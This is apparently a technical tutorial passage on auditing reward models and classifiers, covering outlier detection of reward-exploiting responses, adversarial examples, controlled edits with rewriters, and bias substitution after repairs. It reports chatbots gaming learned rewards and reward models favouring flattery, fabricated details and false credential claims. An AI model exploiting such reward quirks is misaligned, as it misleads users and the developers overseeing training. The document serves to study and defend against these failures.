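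D² = (h − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − m)

Here h is the vector of the new response, m is the average of the earlier vectors, and Σ is their covariance, which describes how much they vary in each direction. The Mahalanobis distance, D, gives more weight to differences in directions where ordinary responses vary less. Suppose two independent features have averages of 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A response at (2, 0) has D² = 4, and one at (0, 0.5) has D² = 25, although its Euclidean distance from the average is smaller. If the vectors follow a normal distribution, about 14% of ordinary responses have a D at least as large as the first response's, and about 4 in a million have one at least as large as the second's. Miao and colleagues flag a response when this share is below 1%.

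In experiments with four language models and 15 datasets, responses that exploited the reward were distant outliers, while normal ones stayed close to the earlier responses. This result depends partly on GPT-4's judgment of which responses were exploiting the reward. It also depends on the special training, so an auditor with an ordinary reward model should first try the method on responses already known to be bad.

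These outliers came from chatbots trained on the reward, so they were not artifacts of an auditor's search. Unusual activations can show that a high reward has little support in the preference data, but a chatbot may still learn to produce the response that earns it.

### How little a maximum determines

Geirhos and colleagues also asked which functions a person could reliably understand from their optima. In their setup, a function f gives each input a score between 0 and 1. A person learns the highest-scoring input, the lowest-scoring input and both scores, then uses any rule to predict the score of every other input. Always guessing the midpoint of the two scores gives an error of at most half the difference between them. The researchers prove that no rule can guarantee a smaller maximum error for neural networks in general. For any network and any rule, there is another network with the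 same highest- and lowest-scoring inputs and the same two scores on which the rule is wrong by at least half that difference for some input.

The proof uses two functions of a number x between 0 and 1. The first stays at 0 until x = 0.5, then rises linearly to 1 at x = 1. The second rises linearly from 0 to 1 at x = 0.5 and stays there. A neural network can compute either exactly. Both have a lowest score of 0 at x = 0 and a highest score of 1 at x = 1. But at x = 0.5 the first is 0 and the second is 1, so any single prediction is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. The same pair shows that the person can't always tell even whether a score is closer to the highest or the lowest.

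Knowing that the score is a plain weighted sum isn't enough, as the footballer example shows. Let s be 1 for stripes and b be 1 for a ball. We can then compare a network that rewards stripes with one that penalises balls.

| Input | Reward s | Reward 1 − b |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes only, returned as the highest | 1 | 1 |
| Ball only, returned as the lowest | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 1 |

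Both networks have the same two optima, but they disagree completely about a photograph with both features. Of the function types Geirhos and colleagues considered, only constants and straight lines in a single variable allow exact prediction of the score. If the person knows that the score changes slowly enough from one input to the next, they can at least tell whether it is closer to its maximum or its minimum.

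These are worst cases. In the experiments described earlier, people predicted activations from synthesised images better than chance. The theorem allows this because a person's guesses may happen to suit a particular network, but the person can't know this in advance from the optima. It is an open question whether ordinary training tends to produce networks that suit human guesses. A list of nine top-scoring photographs has much the same weakness, since nine scores can't determine an unknown function. An auditor can score thousands of other inputs, including the photograph with both stripes and a ball, and the theorem is mainly a reason to do so.

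Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthesised images to explore a network, not to confirm a theory about it, and always together with real examples. Outside auditors have a further reason not to rely on visualisations alone, because people who control a network can falsify them while barely changing its behaviour on ordinary images.

### Rescoring with other models

Two networks trained on the same data should usually share any preference that comes from the data. Nguyen and colleagues evolved images with regular patterns to score highly on one network, then tested them on another.

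| Networks | Both give the image the same class | Both do so with at least 99% probability |
|---|---|---|
| Two ImageNet networks with different random starting weights | 64% | 6% |
| Two digit networks with different random starting weights | 46% | 27% |
| AlexNet and GoogLeNet | 17% to 21% | |

With 1,000 classes, 64% is far more than chance, so many of the images contained something that both networks had learned. But the extreme confidence seldom carried over to the second network. When the two ImageNet networks agreed on the class, the one used in the search gave it the higher probability 97% of the time. An auditor should expect the score to drop somewhat on any other model, because the search selected the input for its score on the first one.

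Rewards from different models have different zero points and scales, so the auditor should compare how many standard deviations the optimum scores above each model's average for ordinary responses to the same prompt. Suppose it scores 6 standard deviations above average on the first model. If two other reward models put it 4 and 5 standard deviations above, they share most of the preference. If they put it at 0.3 and −0.5, the high score is peculiar to the first model. Bukharin and colleagues used a similar comparison to select examples for retraining. They kept a response only if two reward models disagreed about it by at least 1.96 standard deviations more than they typically did about ordinary responses, and they treated such disagreement as a sign that the response was out-of-distribution.

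Reward models built on the same language model can agree because of a preference that came from that language model, as the Gemma-based models did with words about love, so at least one of the models used for comparison should have a different base. A preference that the other models don't share still matters, because a developer who trains a chatbot on a reward model has to deal with that model's quirks.

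### Deleting parts

Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the repeated elements from their images to test whether the repetition mattered. In many images the network's probability fell slightly, so the repetition had been raising it and wasn't only a byproduct of the search. Real photographs rarely contain several pairs of fox ears, and Nguyen and colleagues took the result as a sign that such networks rely more on local features than on an object's overall structure.

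With text, an auditor can delete each phrase in turn. The rewards below are invented.

| Text | Reward |
|---|---|
| Honest answer: \*\* love \*\* cheers friend! | 9.0 |
| Without "Honest answer:" | 8.9 |
| Without the first bold mark | 8.8 |
| Without the second bold mark | 8.7 |
| Without either bold mark | 5.1 |
| Without "cheers friend!" | 7.5 |

The opening phrase probably adds nothing to the reward. Each bold mark also seems to add nothing when deleted alone, but deleting both lowers the reward by 3.9 points, because either one is enough to earn those points. The auditor should therefore try deleting similar parts together. The string is still strange after a deletion, so a bold mark that adds 3.9 points here may add nothing in a paragraph of ordinary advice.

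### Whether strange optima explain ordinary scores

Researchers disagree about whether an unreadable optimum helps explain how a model scores ordinary inputs. The results on activations support the view that it does not. However, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) presents evidence that some patterns that look like noise to people are real, predictive features of the data. The paper studies adversarial examples, which are photographs with changes that are too small to notice but make a classifier give the wrong class. Finding one involves the same kind of search as finding an optimum, except that the search must stay close to a real photograph.

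Their main experiment went as follows.

1. Take a photograph of, say, a dog, and alter it very slightly until a standard network classifies it as a cat.
2. Label the altered photograph "cat", although it still looks like a dog.
3. Do the same for the whole training set, and train a new network on the result.
4. Test the new network on ordinary photographs with the right labels.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (ten classes) | Accuracy on a reduced version of ImageNet |
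|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with the new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with each class always changed to the same other class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most surprising because a network that learned from what people can see in those photographs would call dogs cats and get nearly every test photograph wrong. To reach 43.7%, the new network must have used the tiny alterations, and these must resemble patterns in real photographs of cats. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that classifiers use any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can perceive it. They add that forcing synthesised images to look natural hides features the classifier relies on.

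However, some adversarial examples don't work this way. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that fooled one network but not others trained the same way, and a new network could not learn the real classes from them. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated this in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026). Networks trained on Nakkiran's kind of example reached 11.3% and 7.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, while networks trained on the usual kind reached 62.0% and 33.4%.

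Crawford and colleagues then used rescoring to estimate how common each kind is. They trained four copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights, and counted an example as a quirk of the original if it moved the copies' average output by less than a tenth of the usual difference between real photographs of the two classes. When each pixel value could change by at most 1 brightness level out of 255, 64% of the successful examples were quirks. The share fell to 40% at 3 levels, 15% at 5, and 0.2% at 8.

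This suggests that once a search has some freedom, it mostly exploits patterns the model learned from the data. But these searches all started from real photographs and barely changed them, so the figures may not hold for an optimum found by starting from noise. Crawford and colleagues also warn that the method may fail when training runs differ a lot, as reward models trained on similar data often do.

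An auditor who has only one network can apply random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to an example and check whether the network then classifies it differently. These transformations returned 86% of the adversarial examples designed not to affect other networks to their correct class, but only 4.5% of the usual adversarial examples.

Researchers also disagree about whether the predictive patterns should be called features. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on images containing only such patterns. They used four kinds of training, including ordinary classification, filling in hidden parts of an image, and removing noise. They then measured how useful each network was for classifying CIFAR-10 images, relative to a network trained in the same way on natural images. In the worst of the four cases, the patterns gave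 31% of the accuracy that natural images gave, compared with 79% for images containing only patterns that people can recognise. Li and colleagues call the unrecognisable patterns shortcuts, which is fair, but a classifier that uses a shortcut still gives scores that depend on it, and the auditor wants to explain those scores.

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) take a position in between in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, arguing that some of these patterns look meaningless alone but are entangled with recognisable features, while others are accidents of the dataset. An unreadable optimum might therefore be part of something readable.

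### Training that makes optima readable

The way a network was trained also affects whether its optima make sense. In robust training, a developer minimises the loss on the worst small change to each image instead of the image itself:

average over images of [ maximum over small changes δ of loss(x + δ, y) ]

This discourages the network from relying on patterns that a tiny change can reverse. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) trained a ResNet-50 like this and then maximised its class scores, with no smoothness penalty or learned generator. This produced recognisable animals and objects, and the same procedure turned horses into zebras and rough sketches into realistic pictures. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) reports the same contrast between robust classifiers and standard ones,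 which give imperceptible and meaningless changes.

The noise in ordinary optima therefore depends a great deal on what training allowed the network to use, and is not an unavoidable result of gradient ascent. Geirhos and colleagues found that in a robust network, photographs and synthesised images produced more similar activation, and for some units the best photograph produced slightly higher activation than the synthesised image.

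Santurkar and colleagues began each search for a new image with a blurry sample based on the average and variation of real images in the class, which may explain some of the realism in their results. Readable optima also don't guarantee sensible preferences. One of their robust classifiers for horses and zebras appears to have relied more on the background than on the animal, and their robust ImageNet network classified only 45% of images correctly. An auditor can't substitute such a network for the one a developer uses, because its readable optima reflect different preferences.

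### Crude preferences or poor robustness

Strange inputs also matter for reward models because a chatbot under training may move towards them, as overoptimisation shows. It is still useful to check whether a preference seen in strange inputs affects ordinary responses. In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Riggs and Brinkmann (2024) studied a reward model with roughly 7 billion parameters, trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. They found internal features that affected the reward, then wrote short responses to test them.

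Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its reward. So did telling the user that they were right and the assistant was wrong, which also raised the reward on questions about Mark Twain, whales and planets. Web addresses lowered the reward so much that a response with a made-up link scored below an irrelevant fact about Paris. When a question called for "I don't know", that answer scored lower than a joke about the user's mother. Switching off the network's relevant features reduced many of these differences but often didn't remove them, so the features were only part of the cause.

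One commenter searched the training data for two of these strings.

| String | Only in the preferred response | Only in the rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| `https://` | 199 pairs | 940 pairs |
| I don't know | 165 pairs | 230 pairs |

The counts suggest where both penalties came from. But a blanket penalty for links would favor the wrong response in 17% of the pairs in the first row, and a blanket penalty for "I don't know" would do so in 42% of the pairs in the second. The commenter asked whether the reward model scored ordinary responses so crudely. It might take proper account of other evidence in responses like those in its training data, and use crude rules only when that evidence was missing, as in the short test responses. In that case, the tests would show that the model lacks robustness, but much less about how it scores ordinary responses.

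Riggs thought this was the most likely explanation for the "Thank you" result, since the assistant in the data probably never used that phrase, though Riggs hadn't checked. Riggs attributed the link result more to inconsistent data and a weak reward model. To tell the two explanations apart, the commenter proposed looking at training pairs where the simple rule gives the wrong answer, such as the 199 in which people preferred the response with a link. If the reward model gets most of those right, it has learned more about links than the test responses suggest.

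## Settling disagreements with controlled edits

When exemplars and optima point to different attributes, an auditor can change one attribute of a real input and score it again. The checks for artifacts help the auditor decide which parts of an optimum are worth testing this way. The table lists possible findings from using both methods, their possible causes, and the edit that would distinguish those causes.

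| Where the attribute appears | Possible causes | Edit that decides |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the optimum | The reward favours it but the corpus has few examples; the search left it there by chance; it works only alongside other parts of the string | Add it to ordinary responses |
| Only in the exemplars | It accompanies something else that the reward favours; the reward favours it, but the search was too short or too constrained to produce it | Remove it from high-scoring responses |
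| In both | The reward favours it; the search relied on a generator or language model that had learned the same correlation as the corpus | Add it to ordinary responses and remove it from high-scoring ones |
| In both, with opposite effects | Its effect depends on the prompt, or on how much of it there is; another attribute hides its effect in the corpus | Add and remove it in several amounts, on several kinds of prompt |

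If headings only accompanied accuracy in the earlier example, removing them would leave the rewards unchanged. If the rewards fell, the learned reward would favour headings after all, and the auditor would want to know why the search had produced none. The search may have been limited to strings of 20 tokens, which have little room for headings.

The size of an attribute's effect is its bias strength, the average difference in reward between paired responses:

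bias strength of A = average of [ r(x, y with A) − r(x, y without A) ]

Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt x and ideally differ only in attribute A. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the version with A has a 62% chance of being preferred if its reward is 0.5 higher, and a 92% chance if its reward is 2.5 higher.

Some edits can be made with a template. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of answers to factual and mathematical questions and scored them with five reward models. All five tended to score a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. When only the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy in choosing it over the wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. Since the answers were otherwise unchanged, the hedge must have caused these differences.

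### Searching over descriptions

Most attributes are harder to add than a fixed phrase, so auditors use language models to do the rewriting. Wang and colleagues, who used edits to find the preference for lists in how-to guides, built a search around such rewrites and applied it to Skywork-V2-8B.

1. Write 20 topics, such as medical advice or workplace emails, and have a language model invent prompts for each.
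2. Collect responses from six open language models and score them with the reward model.
3. Show a language model several responses to the same prompt with their scores, and ask which attributes are more common in the ones the reward favours.
4. Have a language model add each proposed attribute to real responses while changing as little else as possible, and calculate the bias strength.
5. Ask a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which version of each response is better.
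6. Keep the attributes that the reward model likes most and the judge likes least, ask for four variations on each, and test those. Repeat for five rounds.
7. Retest the survivors on new prompts, using rewriters from three different companies.

Step 3 is a way of reading exemplars, and the later rounds search for an optimum. But they search over descriptions instead of strings, so the results are readable, and they test each description on ordinary responses.

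The most surprising result began with a typo in one of the sampled responses to political questions. The language model then proposed typos as an attribute that might increase the reward. The table shows how that proposal developed.

| Round | Attribute | Bias strength | Judge prefers the edited version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
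| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

Adding typos lowered the reward, so the explanation drawn from the sample was wrong. Two variations later, the search reached triple spacing, which raised the reward. On unseen political prompts, triple spacing added between 1.00 and 1.27 points, depending on the rewriter, but the judge preferred the edited version only 2% of the time. A check found no triple spaces in the sampled responses, so nobody could have discovered this preference by reading them.

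Wang and colleagues then tried triple spacing on all 20 topics, with 240 measurements per topic. It raised the reward by 2.37 points when users wanted support for a conspiracy theory and by 1.09 on medical questions, but lowered it by 2.20 on requests for help with Python code and by 3.68 on workplace emails. The effect was clearly positive on eleven topics and clearly negative on seven. It averaged only 0.07 over all 20, so pooling the topics would have hidden these differences, as a broad mixture of prompts hid the preference for lists.

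Seventeen attributes, from seven of the topics, reached the final test. Wang and colleagues required a statistically significant effect with at least two of the three rewriters. Thirteen attributes raised the reward by this standard, and for ten of those the judge also preferred the version without the attribute. The other three included ending with "Hope this helps!", which added about 0.9 points to the reward, though the judge had no preference either way. The pipeline therefore confirmed ten biases, meaning undesirable preferences, but an auditor who only wants to know which attributes raise the reward would count thirteen.

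One confirmed attribute, found on questions about events that never happened, was a short, unsourced quotation from a named official. Adding one raised the reward by 1.10 to 1.29 points. Wang and colleagues suspected a broader preference and wrote their own description of it, asking the rewriter for specific, subtly false details about the fictitious event. This raised the reward by 2.52 points (±0.51), but the judge preferred the version with the invented details in only 16% of pairs. The search had found a real attribute, but it was probably one instance of a more general and more harmful preference. An auditor should therefore try broader and narrower versions of any description that passes.

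Several of the original responses that Wang and colleagues print are one-line refusals, such as "I can't help with that." Adding a sentence to one also makes it longer and less abrupt, which may raise the reward whatever the sentence contains. They told the rewriters to preserve length and tone, but this is nearly impossible when the original has five words. A control edit that adds a sentence of similar length without the attribute would help.

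The three rewriters also disagreed more about some attributes than others.

| Topic and attribute | GPT-5-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics: triple spaces | +1.27 | +1.20 | +1.00 |
| Made-up events: quotation from an official | +1.29 | +1.24 | +1.10 |
| Conspiracy theories: advice to gather evidence | +1.73 | +2.08 | −0.17 |
| TikTok ideas: long bullet points | +6.37 | +0.27 | +0.99 |

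A rewriter can lengthen a bullet point in many ways but can triple the spaces in a text in essentially only one. An auditor using a single rewriter might have reported long bullet points as the strongest preference of all, but the attribute failed the final test. It was also the hardest to add, appearing in only 77% of the rewritten responses.

To learn what the pipeline misses, Wang and colleagues planted biases in a reward model and checked whether step 3 proposed them. They used three attributes that a program can detect: opening with a word like "Sure", section headers, and lists. The language model was most likely to propose the right attribute when a good share of the sampled responses had it and a good share did not, and it often missed attributes that were very rare or nearly universal. Each success rate comes from only ten trials. The language model often proposed the "Sure" opening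 even when the planted bonus was tiny compared with the random noise in the scores, so it may be listing any differences it finds, whether or not they are related to the reward.

Later rounds can partly make up for rare attributes, as the triple spaces show. With the total number of candidates held at 320, five rounds of variation gave better results than proposing nearly all of them at the start, although Wang and colleagues ran each version only once. A token search is another source of candidates that no sample contains, such as odd strings.

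### Explanations that fail when tested

In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often plausible explanations drawn from real responses hold up when those responses are edited. They gave a language model two responses to the same prompt, told it which had the higher reward, and had it name three behaviours that might explain the difference. A rewriter then added each behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removed it from the higher-scoring one. If an explanation is correct, the first edit should raise the reward and the second should lower it.

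They also trained small language models to give better explanations. Each model first learned to imitate GPT-4o's explanations. They then trained it on pairs of explanation sets for the same two responses, teaching it to favour the set that had passed both tests over the one that hadn't. The table compares GPT-4o with the best trained model for each of three reward models, on 300 pairs of responses not used in training.

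| Reward model | Explanations from | Passed adding | Passed removing | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | GPT-4o | 46% | 44% | 36% |
| | Trained model | 65% | 59% | 48% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-4o | 50% | 44% | 35% |
| | Trained model | 59% | 52% | 41% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | GPT-4o | 49% | 47% | 38% |
| | Trained model | 61% | 56% | 45% |

An explanation passed a test if the reward moved in the right direction by any amount. If edits moved the reward up or down at random, half the explanations would pass each test and a quarter would pass both, so GPT-4o's 36% is not far above chance. Even after training, more than half of the explanations failed. The rewriter may have caused some of these failures, since a clumsy edit can lower a response's reward even when it adds something that would otherwise raise it.

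He and colleagues asked a judge to choose between the two original responses based on an explanation alone. For FsfairX, the judge picked the higher-scoring response 92% of the time with the trained model's explanations and 75% of the time with GPT-4o's. So most of the trained model's explanations correctly described how the higher-scoring response differed from the other, but about half of them still failed when someone edited that difference. ARGO's rubrics, which predict a reward model's choices, could have the same weakness.

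An edit that changes the reward as predicted can also mislead. For the question "Why can cattle fly?", one explanation was that the reward favours answering directly before giving context. The lower-scoring response was muddled and appeared to suggest that cattle have wings. The rewriter put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the front, and the reward rose from 0.30 to 3.03, but this edit also made the response more accurate. Removing the direct answer from the higher-scoring response lowered the reward by only 1.3 points. That response remained correct, so 1.3 points is probably closer to the effect of directness.

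Removing a behaviour is generally harder than adding one. When He and colleagues simply asked for each edit, a language model judge gave additions an average of 9.4 out of 10 for changing only what they should, and removals 8.0. The average for removals rose to 9.3 when a language model first marked the phrases that showed the behaviour and the rewriter worked from those. An auditor can copy this step with little extra effort.

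### What a rewriter changes by accident

Language models tend to tidy whatever they rewrite. If a model corrects the spelling while changing the tone, the difference in reward will include the effect of the corrections. To account for this, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, ask the model to remove the attribute and then to restore it. They compare the two rewrites with each other instead of comparing either with the original.

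Write Re(y, 1) for a rewrite of y that has the attribute and Re(y, 0) for one that lacks it. The prompt is the same throughout. The estimated effect is

if y has the attribute: r(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − r(Re(y, 0))

if y lacks it: r(Re(y, 1)) − r(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

To test the method, Reber and colleagues needed an attribute with a known effect. They chose whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not matter, and then added typos only to the reviews that start with one.

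| Version | Starts with a vowel | Has typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewritten once | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewritten twice | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of −2.0 for the vowel, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct value, 0. Over the whole set, the single-rewrite estimate became more negative as the number of added typos increased, and so did a plain comparison of reviews with and without an initial vowel. The double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

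Reber and colleagues prove that the double rewrite gives the right average under two assumptions. The accidental changes must be equally likely in both directions, and their effect on the reward must add to the effects of everything else in the text. The first assumption fails if the rewriter corrects spelling when making a text formal but leaves errors in when making it casual. A reward model that penalises typos more heavily in formal text would violate the second. The method also doesn't help if the rewriter misunderstands the attribute, so someone still has to read a sample of the edits.

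The effect of adding an attribute can also differ from the effect of removing it. In one of He and colleagues' examples, a user asked how many legs a MacBook has. Adding a description of the computer's physical structure to a wrong answer raised its reward by 5.7 points, but removing the description from a right answer lowered its reward by 0.7 points. Reber and colleagues therefore estimate the two effects separately. An auditor who wants to explain why exemplars score highly needs the effect of removal. The effect of addition is more relevant to a developer about to train a policy that rarely uses the attribute.

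The correction weakens the evidence for the widely held belief that reward models favour long responses. Reber and colleagues found much smaller effects of length with double rewrites than with plain comparisons of long and short responses, and suggest that the reported bias may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons. They also tested a reward model whose developers had tried to remove a length bias from another model, and double rewrites showed less improvement than the plain comparison did.

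Fein and colleagues found that length affects how reward models rank answers, but not always in the same direction. For each of a set of school mathematics problems, they compared a wrong answer with a right answer of about the same length, averaging 171 words, and with a padded version of the right answer, averaging 477 words. Padding shouldn't affect how often a model ranks the right answer above the wrong one. An older model, based on DeBERTa, ranked the right answer first more often when it was padded, whereas several newer models did so less often. Fein and colleagues connect the reversal to the newer models' training data, which developers had selected to discourage a preference for length. They padded the answers with a single rewrite, so some of the effect may come from other changes to the text. Still, the opposite results mean that an auditor can't assume a length preference in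 either direction.

### Edits to photographs

With images, even deciding what to edit can be difficult. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) used both real and synthesised images to decide. For each of 232 ImageNet classes, they selected the five final-layer features of a robustly trained ResNet-50 that contributed most to the class score, measured by multiplying a feature's average activation by its weight. For each feature, five crowdworkers saw the five photographs that activated it most, heatmaps of the areas responsible, and versions of the photographs altered to increase the activation further.

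One feature shows why they used all three. Its photographs contained a cougar and some wires, and the heatmap covered both. In the altered image the wires became more prominent but the cougar did not, so the feature was evidently about wires.

The workers decided whether each feature belonged to the object, to a separate object or to the background. They judged 160 of the 1,160 features to be spurious, meaning these features tend to appear with the object but aren't part of it. For the classes "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five features were spurious.

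Singla and Feizi then tested whether other networks relied on the same regions. They edited each photograph x by adding random noise where the feature was active:

edited image = x + σ · (z × m)

Here z is random noise, m is a mask with values from 0 to 1 taken from the heatmap, and σ sets the amount of noise. The researchers added noise instead of blacking the region out because the networks had not trained on photographs with black patches, so a drop in accuracy might have come from the unfamiliar patch and not from losing the feature. Language rewrites have an advantage here, since a fluent text is still ordinary with one sentence missing.

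An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 95.4% of the photographs in the class "drake" correctly. Adding noise to any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41.5 percentage points, while adding noise to any of the bird's own regions, such as its head, lowered it by at most 4.6. Someone looking at the top-scoring photographs would see ducks on water and have no reason to suspect that the water mattered more than the bird.

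In 34 of the 93 classes with at least one spurious feature, adding noise to a spurious region reduced accuracy by at least 20% more than adding noise to some core region. The pattern was similar when Singla and Feizi made the amount of noise comparable across masks of different sizes. Accuracy, like probability, depends on the other classes' scores, so an auditor should record the logit as well. These edits only remove features. Pasting water behind a different bird would test the effect of adding one, as Casper and colleagues did when they pasted patches into photographs.

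### A constructed audit

This invented audit shows how much a single edit can settle. A company plans to train a customer-support chatbot on a reward model. A token search keeps returning strings in which the response claims a credential, such as "certified expert here". In a corpus of 10,000 real responses, 100 (1%) make such a claim, but none of the 20 top-scoring responses does. The attribute therefore appears in the synthetic optima but not in the top dataset exemplars.

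The auditor picks 200 ordinary responses without such a claim, each to a different prompt, and has a rewriter add one to each. The reward rises by 0.50 on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 2.0. The standard error is 2.0/√200, or 0.14, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.78.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the result, which would remain significant after correction even if the auditor had tested 20 attributes. The edit raises the reward of ordinary responses, so the claim is not merely an artifact of the search, provided the auditor can rule out accidental changes by the rewriter. The exemplars do not contradict this result. If 1% of responses contain such a claim, a set of 20 would contain 0.2 on average even if the claim had no effect on the reward. If rewards for the same prompt normally have a standard deviation of 2, these claims account for less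 than 0.1% of the variation, far too little to notice in a ranking.

But several other conclusions would go too far.

- **The claim helps most responses by about half a point.** With an average of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 2.0, the reward would have fallen in about 40% of the responses if the differences follow a normal distribution. The claim may help on technical questions and hurt on complaints, as triple spacing helped on some topics and hurt on others.
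- **The claim explains the optimum.** If the optimum scores 9 points above an ordinary response, half a point is a small part of that. The auditor would have to delete the claim from the optimum itself to see what it contributes there.
- **The credential is what matters.** Suppose a control edit, adding an equally long sentence with no claim, raises the reward by 0.35. The credential would then account for only 0.15 points, and with 200 responses and the same spread the auditor couldn't distinguish that from zero.
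- **The reward is mistaken.** Some customers may reasonably want to know that an answer comes from an expert. A chatbot's claim to be one is false, but someone has to make that judgment, because the reward difference doesn't include it.

The result also does not determine what the chatbot will do. By the formula for the regularised optimum, an attribute worth 0.5 points multiplies its odds by exp(0.5β). If the reference model claims a credential in 1% of its responses, the trained chatbot would do so in 1.6% at β = 1, 7% at β = 4 and 60% at β = 10. These figures assume that the claim adds 0.5 points in every context. A chatbot that learns to claim a credential only where this raises the reward could do so considerably more often when β is low.

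The auditor's next step is to remove the claims from the 100 real responses that have them, using the double rewrite in both directions, and to break the results down by question type. Quadrupling the number of responses would halve the interval's width.

### Auditing again after a repair

Suppose the company now subtracts half a point from any response that claims a credential. The controlled edit would then have no average effect on the score, but the repair could still fail. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows that removing one bias can lead a policy to exploit another.

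They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the reward from Skywork-V2-8B, the model that favours triple spaces, and subtracted a penalty for length:

repaired reward = r(x, y) − λ · (number of tokens)/100

They ran the training four times at each of three values of λ. The table compares no penalty with the strongest penalty. The fourth row gives the chance that a right answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one.

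| | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |
| Average confidence the policy states | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Confidence separates right from wrong | 0.72 | 0.65 |

The penalty made responses shorter, as intended, but it also made the policy more confident and less accurate. Without the penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the change. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, was unaffected, so an auditor who checked only MMLU would have missed the damage.

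Lamparth and colleagues think that a length penalty discourages hedging, which fits Fein and colleagues' finding that the same reward model prefers flat statements. Some of the accuracy might instead be lost simply because a shorter answer leaves less room to work out a fact before stating it. The experiment covers only one policy and one reward model, so it shows that substitution can happen but not how common it is.

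They also prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of audit data can rule it out, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every response. The proof changes only the reference model and keeps the reward, the repair and the audit data the same. Every score on the audit data is then identical, but training leads to a successful repair with one reference model, a new bias with another and lower quality with a third. The result also applies to scores from controlled edits to a fixed set of responses. These can show that the reward no longer favours an attribute on those responses, but not what a policy will do instead.

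To find that out, the auditor has to compare a policy optimised against the original reward with one optimised against the repaired reward. Lamparth and colleagues classify the outcome by whether quality changed and whether any other unwanted attribute became more or less common.

| Quality of the policy's responses | No other unwanted attribute changed | Another unwanted attribute changed |
|---|---|---|
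| Rose | Successful repair | Improvement, but with side effects |
| Stayed the same | No practical effect | Bias substitution |
| Fell | Overcorrection | Bias substitution |

None of the 30 published works on repairs in the survey reported enough to establish that a repair had succeeded. Twelve showed that the policy had improved but did not measure the other necessary attributes.

Even the measure of the repaired attribute can mislead. One published method estimates how reward depends on length and subtracts the estimate. When Lamparth and colleagues applied it to five reward models, the average size of the correlation between length and reward, pooled over all prompts, fell from 0.316 to 0.037 on a set of general requests. But within prompts, all four of the leading models now favoured shorter responses, three of them with a stronger correlation than they had started with. Only the within-prompt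 correlation matters for best-of-N sampling, because it compares responses to the same prompt.

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, show how an overall score can hide this. They applied the same length correction to FsfairX and tested it on RM-Bench, a benchmark with an easy part, where the better response is more elaborately formatted, and a hard part, where it is plainer. Accuracy rose from 50% to 80% on the hard part and fell from 88% to 60% on the easy part, while overall accuracy stayed at 71%. The correction had replaced the reward model's preference for elaborate responses with a preference against them. Their own method, which fixes the activity of neurons associated with five style biases, avoided such large trade-offs. However, it made both of their reward models slightly less accurate on pairs where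 the better response had fewer paragraphs, even though paragraph count was one of the five biases it was meant to correct.

A new audit after a repair should therefore include the following steps.

1. Repeat the edits for the repaired attribute, adding and removing it within the same prompts, and look for an effect in the opposite direction.
2. Repeat the edits for attributes that tend to accompany it. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and flattery.
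3. Optimise against both the original and the repaired reward, by best-of-N sampling or a short training run, with at least two different reference models.
4. Compare the resulting responses for quality and for each of those attributes. Check whether the repair changed the scale of the reward, because doubling every reward has the same effect on training as doubling β.
5. Run the search again on the repaired reward and read its new exemplars, since the policy may have moved to an attribute that nobody thought to measure.
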